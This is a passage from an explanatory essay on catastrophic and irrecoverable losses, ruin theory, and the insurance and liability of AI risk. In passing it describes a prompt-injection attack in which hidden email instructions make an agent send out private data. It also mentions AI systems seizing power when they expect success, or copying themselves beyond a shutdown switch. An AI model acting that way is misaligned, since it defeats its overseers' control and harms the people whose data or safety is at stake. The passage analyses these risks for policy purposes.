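When the average loss is infinite or unknown, one remedy is to set an upper limit on the loss. An epidemic can't kill more people than are alive, so Cirillo and Taleb used the world's population as the maximum. They transformed the data so that the maximum became infinite, fitted a heavy tail, and converted the result back to the original scale. This gave a mean of 7 million deaths per epidemic, compared with a historical average of 4.9 million. For wars, the same method gave means about two to three times the historical averages.

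This works well when people know the maximum fairly precisely. Raising the assumed world population from 7.2 to 9 billion increased the mean for large wars by only about 9%. The maximum cost of a nuclear accident is much less certain. Wheatley and colleagues put the expected yearly damage worldwide at about $1.5 billion if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, and $5.5 billion if the worst could cost ten times as much.

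Insurers can instead set a maximum by contract. With α at 0.55 and a minimum loss of $20 million, a policy that pays up to $1 billion has an expected payout of about $234 million per accident, however bad accidents can get. But about one accident in nine would exceed the limit, and someone else would have to bear the rest of the loss.

It is also possible to choose precautions that make sense across the whole range of plausible tails. Suppose a bank's AI payment agents cause one loss above $1 million a year, and no loss can exceed $10 billion. A limit on transactions would stop any loss at $50 million. On average it would save this much:

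| α | Yearly saving |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | $260,000 |
| 1.1 | $2.8 million |
| 0.7 | $42 million |

If the limit costs $200,000 a year in delayed payments, the bank should adopt it whichever exponent is right. If it costs $10 million, the decision depends on the exponent, and the bank would do better to look for a cheaper limit than to rely on an average of its past losses.

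## Losses that cannot be recovered from

Whether a loss can be recovered from depends on what is left afterwards. A large bank that loses $50 million to a faulty payment agent can pay the bill and fix the agent, but the same loss might force a small bank to close, leaving it no way to earn the money back. The Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and Europe recovered. A loss could also be irrecoverable without killing everyone, as when people survive an AI takeover but never regain control. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper on extinction risk, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, which covers such cases by including outcomes that "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life.

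Averages can hide unrecoverable losses. Suppose a gambler stakes everything on a coin toss that either triples the money or loses it, then stakes whatever is left on the next toss. Each toss gains 50% on average. After ten tosses, such gamblers have about 58 times their starting money on average, but 1,023 out of every 1,024 have nothing.

### An insurer's chance of ruin

In 1903 the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg began to work out how likely an insurer is to go bankrupt. In his model, which Harald Cramér developed in the 1930s, the insurer starts with capital *u* and collects premiums at a steady rate *c*. Claims arrive at random, as in the compound Poisson model, so the capital at time *t* is

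$$U(t) = u + ct - \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} X_i$$

where *N*(*t*) is the number of claims so far and each *X* is the size of one claim. Ruin means that *U* falls below zero at any time. If premiums only equal the average claims, ruin is certain in the end, however much capital the insurer starts with. It therefore adds a loading θ and charges (1 + θ) times the average claims.

Lundberg found an upper limit on the chance of eventual ruin, ψ(*u*):

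$$\psi(u) \le e^{-Ru}, \qquad \text{where } E[e^{RX}] = 1 + (1+\theta)\,mR$$

Here *m* is the average claim and *R* is the positive solution of the second equation. Each extra unit of capital lowers the limit by the same factor, and a higher loading makes *R* larger. If claims follow an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, there is also an exact formula. Chen (2024), in *M11 Ruin probability and reinsurance*, a set of university lecture notes, gives it as

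$$\psi(u) = \frac{1}{1+\theta}\exp\left(-\frac{\theta u}{(1+\theta)\,m}\right)$$

An insurer that charges premiums 20% above expected claims and holds capital equal to 20 average claims has about a 3% chance of ever being ruined. Lundberg's upper bound on that chance is 3.6%.

| Starting capital, in average claims | Ruin with 10% loading | Ruin with 20% loading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 83% |
| 10 | 37% | 16% |
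| 20 | 15% | 3% |
| 40 | 2.4% | 0.1% |

The insurer has a 97% chance of lasting forever because its premiums exceed its claims on average. Its capital tends to grow, so each year it survives tends to make the next year safer.

The 3% figure depends on the insurer being able to raise enough capital and on each claim being small relative to that capital. With exponential claims, the chance that any one claim exceeds 20 times the average is about 1 in 500 million. Ruin therefore takes a long run of bad luck, and a real insurer would usually have time to raise its premiums or find new investors. The model leaves out these responses. Chen (2026) points out in *M8 Ruin Models* that the model also ignores expenses, interest and reinsurance.

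Heavy-tailed claims remove the warning. In that case ruin is essentially due to one very large claim, according to *Ruin Probabilities for Risk Process in a Regime Switching Environment* (2021). Lundberg's limit no longer applies, because no value of *R* solves the equation. For many heavy-tailed distributions and large amounts of capital, *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (2019) gives an approximation that amounts to

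$$\psi(u) \approx \frac{1}{\theta m}\int_u^\infty P(X > z)\,dz$$

If claim sizes are exponentially distributed and premiums are set 20% above expected claims, an insurer can cut its chance of ruin tenfold by adding capital worth about 14 average claims. If claim sizes follow a Pareto distribution with an α of 1.5, it would need about 100 times its original capital for the same reduction. Humanity is in a worse position than the insurer in either case, since it has no outside investors and a single event could destroy everything it has.

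### How yearly risks add up

If the chance of an irrecoverable loss is *p* every year, the chance that it happens within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A constant risk of 0.1% a year gives 9.5% over a century, and 1% a year gives 63%. For any constant risk above zero, the chance approaches 100% as the number of years grows.

In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) asks how fast the yearly risk must fall for something to have a chance of lasting forever. He measures total risk in "years at risk", the number of years at the starting level that would be equally dangerous. If each year's risk is a fraction *b* of the previous year's, the total is about 1/(1 − *b*) years. A risk that starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year is therefore about as dangerous as ten years at 1%.

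| Yearly risk | Total over a century | Total for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, constant | 9.5% | Certain |
| 1%, constant | 63% | Certain |
| 1%, falling by a tenth each year | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 5% | Certain |
| 1% divided by the square of that number | 1.6% | 1.6% |

Long survival requires the yearly risk to keep falling fast enough, but the risk never has to reach zero. Even when catastrophe is certain eventually, that certainty can mean very little in practice. In the fourth row, the risk falls slightly too slowly to avoid eventual catastrophe, yet the chance of surviving the first million years is about 87%.

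Making copies is one way to reduce the risk. Eubanks imagines someone who stores data on hard drives that each have a 50% chance of failing in a year. The owner adds one drive every year and replaces any that fail. If the drives fail independently, the data have a 29% chance of lasting forever. But if every year carries the same chance of an event that destroys all the drives, such as a comet hitting the planet, the data will eventually be lost however many drives there are.

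### Refusing any risk of ruin

People usually make technology safer by trial and error. Bostrom argued in 2002 that this can't work for existential risks, because nobody could learn from the first error. Eubanks illustrates the problem with a case where acting is safe on every odd-numbered turn except turn 999, when it is fatal. A species with many varied members will probably include a few that happen to rest on that turn, and they can repopulate. A single civilisation that has acted safely on all 499 earlier odd turns has no reason in that record to stop. It can survive only by predicting the danger from other evidence.

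In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues argue that society should refuse any action suspected of risking ruin until scientists are nearly certain it is safe, and that whoever proposes the action must supply the evidence. They apply this rule only to harm that could spread through a whole system and never be undone, and accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for everything else. They would therefore allow nuclear power on a small scale, because a meltdown does local damage, but would severely restrict genetically modified crops, which they think could spread out of control.

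They argue mathematically that anyone who accepts a small risk of ruin once has the same reason to accept it again. With enough repetitions, even a 1-in-10,000 risk leads to ruin, so they conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable. This conclusion is too strong, because a 1-in-10,000 risk that society takes once is still 1 in 10,000, and the total stays small if later risks shrink quickly. But they are right that judging each risk separately isn't enough. A society that approves 100 technologies, each with a 0.1% chance of ending it, has accepted a total risk of 9.5%. It would need a limit on the combined risk, like the American limit for rocket launches.

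The rule is also hard to apply, because it doesn't settle which suspicions deserve attention. Critics ask whether we should take precautions against the Loch Ness monster, since nobody has proved it doesn't exist. Taleb and colleagues answer that the monster could only harm people at Loch Ness. But someone could just as easily invent an implausible story about something that destroys the whole world. Their verdict on genetically modified crops depends almost entirely on whether such crops could cause a global disaster, and many biologists would say they couldn't.

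### When every option carries some risk

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the precautionary principle forbids everything, including precautions. Banning nuclear power, for example, may mean burning more coal, which also kills people. Sunstein argues that the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some risks, often out of a belief that nature is benign.

Taleb and colleagues reply that Sunstein fails to separate local harm from global ruin. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic may die, but the mistake doesn't spread to everyone else. This distinction is a good answer for ordinary risks, and Sunstein himself has defended a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes. But the distinction doesn't help when every option could end in ruin.

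Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that humanity already faces such a choice. If the risk of catastrophe at time *t* is δ<sub>*t*</sub>, the chance of surviving for ever is

$$S_\infty = e^{-\int_0^\infty \delta_t\,dt}$$

Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is above zero only if the yearly risks of catastrophe add up to a finite total. If technology stopped advancing today, existing dangers such as nuclear weapons would remain, and catastrophe would eventually be certain. Suppose instead that a dangerous period with a 0.1% yearly risk lies between us and a safer stage of technology. Crossing it in 50 years instead of 100 would cut the chance of catastrophe during that period from 9.5% to 4.9%. Richer societies may also be willing to spend more on safety. The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that risk is typically lowest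 when technology grows at a rate above zero.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that speed helps only if technology is leading to a safer world and protective technologies advance as fast as dangerous ones. Their result also changes if the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from living with it. If an experiment has a fixed chance of ending the world, doing it sooner doesn't make it safer, and never doing it avoids the risk altogether. Superhuman AI may be largely a danger of this kind.

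Suppose that building such an AI has a 2% chance of causing extinction, and that if it goes well it will end all other existential risks. If those other risks are 0.1% a year, waiting ten years adds about 1% of risk, so the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the 2% chance at least in half. But if nearly all of the other risk comes from nature, waiting adds very little. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural extinction risk is below 1 in 870,000 a year, which makes it less than 1 in 87,000 over ten years. The case against delay therefore depends on how large the other man-made risks are and whether AI would remove them.

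Delay also means giving up benefits. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who can have faster growth from AI at the cost of some extinction risk. How much risk the planner will accept depends on η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If η is above 1, the planner will accept very little extinction risk however fast the growth, because no amount of consumption can raise well-being above a certain ceiling. If η is 1 or less, the planner will accept much more risk. Consumption is only part of what people would gain, though, and someone with an incurable disease might reasonably accept more risk than this planner would.

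### Systems that must work the first time

Engineers sometimes build things that work on the first try. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built a component of the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They couldn't test it there in advance, but it worked. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes asks whether their methods would work for AGI.

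The engineers had an exact specification of what the device should do and in what conditions. They understood how each part affected the device's performance. They tested it with heat, vibration and radiation, and compared detailed measurements with their predictions so that a mismatch would reveal anything they had missed.

Byrnes argues that nobody yet knows how to apply the engineers' methods to AGI. Much of AGI's economic value would come from doing things that nobody has thought of, as Jeff Bezos did in founding and running Amazon. In 1994 no one could have specified how to run Amazon's cloud computing business, because that kind of business didn't exist. People also don't understand AI systems well enough to predict how they will behave in conditions very different from the tests. Yet the first time such systems have a real opportunity to seize power permanently, they must not take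 it. Byrnes therefore considers the engineers' methods a bare minimum for AGI.

One objection is that AI will improve gradually, so developers can learn from weaker systems. Byrnes compares this to checking whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere by first setting off one a tenth the size. The comparison is fair if the danger appears only above some level of ability, as it might with a model that tries to seize power only when it expects to succeed. It is less fair if weaker systems fail in the same way on a smaller scale, as reactors did before Three Mile Island.

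Another objection is that developers only need to specify what an AI must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes answers that a capable AI that followed any list of prohibitions to the letter would find loopholes in it. If the AI could reliably follow the spirit of the prohibitions, the list could be as short as "Don't do bad things." Developers don't know how to guarantee either kind of obedience.

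Readers of the essay suggested several ways around the problem:

- **Redundancy.** A data centre would run many AI systems. If 0.1% of them were misaligned, the others could police them, much as reliable institutions consist of unreliable people.
- **Physical limits.** Engineers can't predict everything an AI will do, but they can build a reliable switch that cuts the power to its data centre.
- **Hazardous states.** Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety, has developed methods that start from the outcomes to avoid and the conditions that make them possible. A device that lightning would destroy, for example, should never be outside in a thunderstorm.
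- **Narrower systems.** An AI that only proves theorems could be very useful while having few ways to affect the world.

Redundancy helps much less against common-cause failures, which are likely if the systems are copies of one model. A power switch is simple enough for ordinary engineering, but it works only if someone realises in time that they should use it and the AI has not copied itself elsewhere. Narrow systems avoid more of the problem. Byrnes answered a similar proposal by saying that making a car reliable at low speed on a dry indoor track doesn't make it safe on a wet road. That is true, but people could decide to keep the car indoors. Byrnes doubts that they would, given how much money a fully autonomous AI could make.

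### Whether safety work can make failure worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that safety work itself may increase the danger. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her falling, so giving it to her would turn a few broken bones into a fatal accident. Their argument about AI has four premises:

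1. A serious failure will happen. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be.
3. Safety work means that AI will probably be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

The argument for the first premise is that safety depends on fallible people and equipment, and that preventing harm takes much finer control than causing it. Even if safety kept pace with power on average, one temporary lapse could be disastrous. These are good reasons to expect safety to be difficult, but failure is certain only if the yearly risk doesn't fall fast enough. If human error kept that risk from ever falling below one in a million, failure would eventually be certain but could take about a million years on average.

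The argument can survive without certainty, though. Suppose that without safety work an early failure kills 10,000 people, after which there is still a chance *r* of a later failure that kills all 8 billion. With safety work there is no early failure, and the chance of the later one is *p*. Safety work increases expected deaths only if

$$p - r > \frac{10{,}000}{8 \times 10^{9}} = \frac{1}{800{,}000}$$

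The result therefore depends mostly on whether an early disaster would prevent a later one more effectively than safety work would. If the early disaster ended the development of dangerous AI, *r* would be zero and even a small *p* would make safety work harmful. If developers carried on as before, safety work would save 10,000 lives.

Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar objection. A terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and we can save only the village. Saving it means the first attack will be the larger one on the town, but we should obviously still save it. They reply that the later AI catastrophe may not be inevitable, and that a small disaster might make people more careful. The nuclear record is mixed. Operators improved their training after Three Mile Island, but a similar incident at Davis-Besse eighteen months earlier hadn't prevented that accident.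 Developers could also learn from near misses, which kill no one.

The second premise fails above a certain height. Once a fall would be fatal, climbing higher doesn't make it worse, and delaying the fall gives the climber more time alive. Cappelen and colleagues accept this for the climber but suggest that the harm from AI may have no such limit, since AI could torture people instead of killing them.

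Whether the third premise holds depends on the kind of safety work. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to measures that only limit the damage, such as antiviral drugs. They also allow that handles on the rock might be a good idea, because a falling climber could grab them. A rule that halts training until a model passes certain tests slows the climb. Work that makes a model reliable enough to sell is more like chalk, because the sales help pay for a more powerful model.

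## What can be insured, and who pays beyond that

A company can recover from most losses if someone else pays for them, but insurers don't accept every risk. In 1982 the actuary Baruch Berliner set out eight criteria for deciding which risks private insurers can cover. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, condense them into six:

1. The loss happens by chance, as far as the policyholder is concerned.
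2. The insurer can estimate how likely the loss is and how large it would be.
3. Different policyholders' losses are mostly independent.
4. The largest possible loss has a limit.
5. The insurer can charge a premium that covers its costs and that customers will pay.
6. Having insurance doesn't tempt policyholders to cause losses or stop preventing them. Economists call this temptation moral hazard.

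Few risks fully meet all six conditions. Hurricanes, for example, hit many policyholders at once, but insurers cover them with the help of reinsurance. A risk becomes uninsurable when it fails a condition so badly that no price or contract can make up for it.

### Testing AI losses against the conditions

A chatbot that invents a refund policy causes its company an accidental loss. Exaggerating what an AI can do, known as AI-washing, is deliberate, and insurers have long refused to cover deliberate acts. A harder case is an AI agent that can see private data, reads material written by strangers and can send messages to the outside world. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can hide instructions in an email that make the agent send out the data. This weakness is part of the design, so Leung and colleagues think companies need to control it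 before insurers can cover it.

The frequency of losses is hard to estimate because AI changes so fast. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can finish alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, today's agents can finish tasks about 500 times longer than the agents involved in claims from three years ago could. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers set prices partly by testing each customer's current system, much as cyber insurers use simulated break-ins. Such tests can measure how often an agent gets an order wrong, but they reveal much less about disasters that have never happened.

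Of the conditions for insurability, AI falls furthest short on independence between losses. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Suppose an insurer has sold 10,000 policies that each pay up to $1 million, and a quarter of the customers use the same model. A fault in that model could cause up to $2.5 billion in claims at once. The insurer may not know about this exposure, because many customers buy software from suppliers that use the model. Leung and colleagues consider this kind of accumulation the only truly new problem among the hardest cases they studied. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who said insurers may be able to absorb a very large AI loss at one company but can't readily price a developer's mistake that affects many companies at once.

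Insurers can cap their loss on any one policy by contract, but a cap doesn't prevent one event from causing claims on many policies at once. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude failures of the underlying models for now. This would protect insurers but leave customers without cover for the failures they can do least to prevent.

An insurer can manage moral hazard when it can see how careful the policyholder is. A deductible, which makes the policyholder pay part of each loss, also gives the policyholder a reason to check its agents. Whether the premium is affordable depends largely on the other conditions, since uncertainty and accumulation both raise the capital an insurer needs.

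Ordinary AI errors at individual companies therefore look insurable. A failure of a widely used model is insurable only up to a total that depends on how much capital insurers will risk on it.

### The market in 2026

Insurers currently deal with AI losses in three ways:

| Position | What the policy does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | Names an AI failure and covers it | Munich Re for models that become less accurate, Armilla for false answers, Coalition for deepfake fraud |
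| Silent | Does not mention AI, so cover depends on how the wording applies | Older cyber, professional liability and crime policies |
| Excluded | Names AI losses and refuses to pay | Clauses from Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers |

Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats with a total of 26 insurance products, older types of policy and exclusions. Three people separately judged each of the 1,430 combinations, using insurers' public materials, regulatory filings and press reports. The team found that different insurers are specialising in different types of AI failure, while exclusions are reducing uncertainty by removing cover.

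The study shows what insurers say they cover, which may differ from what they would pay. When an insurer's web page said a product covered "hallucination", meaning false answers, the researchers counted it as cover without seeing the contract. They describe their count of affirmative cover as an upper bound.

According to Trout and colleagues, most of the exposure is still silent, meaning that policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude it. Cyber insurance went through the same stage. When the NotPetya malware spread in 2017, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies. Its insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war, but New Jersey courts sided with Merck. After the attack, Lloyd's, the London insurance market, told its insurers to state whether their policies covered cyber losses.

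Underwriters may be overestimating how well their customers manage AI risk. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed it adequately. In another survey, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

Insurers' growing use of exclusions worries people who want companies to adopt AI quickly. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes four government measures to build a market in which insurance speeds up adoption. Trout and colleagues share that aim, and think insurers could offer coverage limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if they pool incident data, agree on standards and build catastrophe models together. Those limits would be enough for a very bad failure at one large company,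 but far too low for a societal-scale loss.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its initial public offering on 26 October 2026. In it, the company warns that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). It says its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

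A prospectus is poor evidence of how likely a disaster is, because companies have legal reasons to mention every danger they can think of. Anthropic's warning about insurance is more informative, because its insurance has already paid only part of a large loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Anthropic has also promised to cover some losses for others with no upper limit.

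In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) estimates that private insurers could cover one company for at most about $20 billion. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, pay out in the low billions, and some companies hold several. Policies also almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, so Trout concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

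### Companies that can't pay

If insurance runs out, victims can sue the developer, but they can't collect more than it has. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when its assets are too small to pay what a court might order. Because its losses are capped, such a company has less reason to prevent an accident. Suppose a developer has $20 billion, and an accident would do $200 billion of damage. A safeguard that lowers the chance of the accident by 0.1 percentage points prevents an expected loss of $200 million. But the developer can lose only $20 billion, so the safeguard reduces its own expected loss by just $20 million. It would refuse to spend $50 million on the safeguard, even though society would gain four times that amount.

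Trout asked which developers could pay $20 billion out of their own money. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Many start-ups would probably go bankrupt, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to persuade investors to rescue them. Anthropic now has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), although it has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. A $20 billion judgment would no longer ruin it, but a societal-scale loss of several hundred billion dollars still could.

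### How nuclear operators share the cost

Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s. Private insurers would cover a reactor for no more than $60 million, and companies were unwilling to build reactors if larger claims could bankrupt them. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to buy the available insurance, promised $500 million of government money above it, and capped liability at the total. As the industry grew, the operators took over the government's share of the coverage.

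Since 2024 the money for an accident at a large American plant has come from these layers:

| Layer | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance that each operator must buy | $500 million per site | Private insurers |
| Shared retrospective premiums | About $15.8 billion | The operators of all 95 or so reactors, up to about $166 million for each |
| Anything more | No fixed amount | Congress decides |

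Operators pay a retrospective premium only after an accident, in instalments of no more than about $25 million per reactor a year, so one disaster shouldn't bankrupt the rest of the industry. No accident has yet required it. Three Mile Island led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs, which the private insurers paid.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar scheme for AI. The developer of an advanced model would have to carry insurance against "critical AI occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer would be liable even if it had taken reasonable care, and victims could not sue anyone else. This would avoid years of argument over whether the developer, the customer or a software supplier was at fault, and insurers would have to set aside money for only one of them.

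There are far fewer AI developers than reactors, so each developer's share would be much larger. If five developers shared a $100 billion layer, each might owe $20 billion. They might also owe it just as their income fell, because a disaster with one model could lead governments to shut down similar models everywhere. The nuclear scheme has this weakness too, since Japan took all its reactors out of service after Fukushima.

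### Whether a cap is a subsidy

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call its liability limit a subsidy, and they have a point, since the operator doesn't pay for damage above the limit. If an accident costs $200 billion, the layers cover about $16 billion and leave $184 billion uncovered. If large early releases of radiation happen once in 100,000 reactor-years, which is the regulator's goal, the expected uncovered loss is about $1.8 million a year per reactor. If the true rate is ten times higher, the loss is about $18 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at about $600,000 a year per reactor. A private insurer would charge much more than the expected loss, so the benefit to operators may be larger than any of these figures.

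Trout answers that liability always has a limit, because a bankrupt company stops paying. A cap well above a developer's assets, together with compulsory insurance up to that cap, would make the developer responsible for more than it is now. Trout adds that a cap much higher than about $200 billion probably wouldn't make developers more careful and would only make them do less.

That answer was stronger in 2024, when the leading start-ups had far less money. A $20 billion cap would now protect Anthropic from claims it could pay, which would be a subsidy. The cap would have to rise with developers' wealth, and private insurers could cover only a small part of it. Reducing the activity could also be a benefit if it is dangerous enough. Whether a higher cap would be too strict depends on how dangerous advanced AI is, which nobody knows.

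### The government backstop for terrorism

The attacks of September 2001 cost insurers more than $30 billion. Reinsurers then stopped covering terrorism, and many insurers began to exclude it. According to Trout and colleagues, the loss of cover froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and commits the government to paying part of any large loss.

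Under the terms Congress set in 2019, the government helps only if an attack causes at least $200 million in insured losses. Each insurer first pays a deductible of 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant types of insurance. The government then pays 80% of the rest, until total losses reach $100 billion in a year. Suppose an insurer with $1 billion in premiums faces $1 billion in claims. It pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $800 million, or $360 million in total. The government pays the other $640 million.

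This backstop brought insurers back, and it paid no claims in its first two decades. The government charges nothing for it in advance and recovers some of its costs afterwards through surcharges on policyholders in general. Providing the backstop free in advance is fairly harmless for terrorism, because the owner of an office block can do little to prevent an attack. But an AI developer can do a great deal to prevent its own system from failing, and a free backstop would remove much of the developer's financial reason to do so.

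### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers can also sell risk to investors outside the insurance industry. In a catastrophe bond, investors put, say, $100 million into a separate account and receive interest that includes a premium from the insurer. If a specified disaster happens within about three years, the insurer gets some or all of the $100 million. Otherwise the investors get it back. Because the money is already in the account, the insurer doesn't have to worry about whether the investors can pay.

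By 2025 investors held more than $50 billion of catastrophe bonds, mostly covering hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors like these bonds partly because a hurricane has little effect on the rest of their investments. In 2023 several insurers sold the first bonds covering cyberattacks, most of them for $150 million or less.

Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, have proposed catastrophe bonds for AI, with developers paying for the cover. Investors would demand a higher return from developers whose systems they thought were more dangerous. A careful developer would therefore pay less, and the public could see the difference in price.

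Bonds for AI disasters would lack two features that make hurricane bonds work. A serious AI disaster might cause share prices to collapse, so investors would demand a higher return for the risk of losing money on the bond and their shares at the same time. The bond also needs a trigger that nobody can dispute. Wind speed is easy to measure, but it might take years to establish that a particular model caused a power cut. The pandemic bonds that the World Bank issued in 2017 had a complicated trigger based on the number of deaths, how fast that number was growing and the time since the outbreak began. They paid about $196 million for Covid-19, but only in April 2020, after the virus had spread around the world.

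### Charging for disasters that nobody can pay for

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and require anyone training a model above a certain size to pay a fee beforehand. Officials would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would supply the probabilities. The fee would rise with the amount of computing used. Trout contrasts this with the fees that nuclear operators once paid for government coverage. Those fees depended only on the plant's maximum power, so an operator couldn't lower them by running its plant more safely.

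Developers would have a reason to give low estimates, since the estimates affect their fees. Trout's remedy is a scoring method called the Bayesian truth serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each possible answer. Experts earn more for answers that prove more common than the group predicted. If 30% of experts choose "1 in 1,000" and the group expected only 20% to do so, that answer scores well, since log(30/20) is positive. An expert does best by answering honestly, as long as most of the others do too. Trout would therefore have independent experts greatly outnumber the developers, and might ignore a developer's own estimate when setting its fee.

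The method can reward experts for answering honestly, but if they all rely on the same weak arguments, the survey result will still be an average of guesses.

The revenue would help pay for safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add money according to a formula that favours projects with many supporters:

$$\text{Total funding} = \left(\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}\right)^2$$

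Here *c*<sub>i</sub> is what each developer gives. A project that gets $4 million from one developer receives nothing extra. If four developers give $1 million each, the total rises to $16 million. The formula is meant to favour research that helps the whole industry, which no single company has enough reason to fund. Trout would punish collusion, since developers could otherwise support one another's projects to collect the extra money.

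Weil has proposed that courts instead award punitive damages when a developer's system causes an accident that the developer can pay for, but that shows the system also risked something much worse. These damages would cover the disaster that didn't happen. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million accident and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The disaster has an expected cost of $10 million. Because the developer would face punitive damages only if the smaller accident happened, the damages would have to be $1 billion to make the developer take the full risk into account.

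Trout objects that American courts have never used punitive damages this way, and that doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. It may be hard to find smaller accidents that are reliable signs of the larger danger. Juries' estimates would vary so much that developers might prefer to spend money on lawyers. But under Weil's proposal the court would have the advantage of examining an actual accident, with records and witnesses, whereas Trout's experts would answer questions about hypothetical ones.

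The proposals differ more when the danger is extinction. If each life is worth $10 million, roughly the value American agencies use, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, even without counting future generations. A one-in-a-million chance of that has an expected cost of $80 billion. Under Weil's approach, if the smaller accident has a 1% chance, the punitive damages would have to be $8 trillion. A developer with $131 billion couldn't pay that, so its expected payment would be about $1.3 billion, about a sixtieth of the expected cost. Trout's fee avoids this problem because the developer must pay it before starting training.

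But the fee would soon become too large to pay:

| Chance that a training run leads to extinction | Fee equal to the expected loss |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | $80 million |
| 1 in a million | $80 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8 trillion |

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, even the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. That figure covers all AI systems, but if one training run accounted for a fortieth of it, that run's chance of causing extinction would be about 1 in 10,000, and nobody could afford the fee. A government that based the fee on such estimates would in effect ban the largest training runs, which it could do more simply by law. The fee is more useful for disasters that society could survive, where the amounts are large but a developer might be able to pay.

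### Whether insurance makes technology safer

Car insurers in the United States tested how well cars protected people in crashes long before the government did, and they later lobbied for compulsory airbags. In one study that Trout cites, drivers who let their insurer monitor them for a possible discount were already safer than average, and monitoring made them 30% safer still. Supporters of "regulation by insurance" hope insurers will do something similar in AI by inspecting developers and charging careless ones more.

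Insurance can also make people less careful, and another of Trout's sources found strong evidence of this among drivers. Liability insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm. Some employment insurers concentrate on teaching companies how to avoid discrimination lawsuits, and some cyber insurers hire lawyers who hide damaging facts about a breach. Insurers that compete for customers may also charge too little and ask few questions.

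Trout's answer is that insurance makes an activity safer if insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages. This is most likely if:

- the policyholders are few and know a lot about the risk;
- the law clearly states who is liable, and changes slowly;
- harm appears soon after the mistake that caused it;
- the losses don't come mainly from criminals, who adapt to precautions;
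- the insurer doesn't lose customers to rivals when it demands more safety.

A long delay between mistake and harm can keep insurance premiums from discouraging carelessness. People who breathed asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s fell ill decades later, so insurers couldn't raise a careless company's premium in time to make it more careful.

Frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, has few developers, and they know more about their models than anyone else. It meets the other conditions less well because the law is unsettled, the technology changes within months, and some of the worst scenarios involve terrorists or other criminals.

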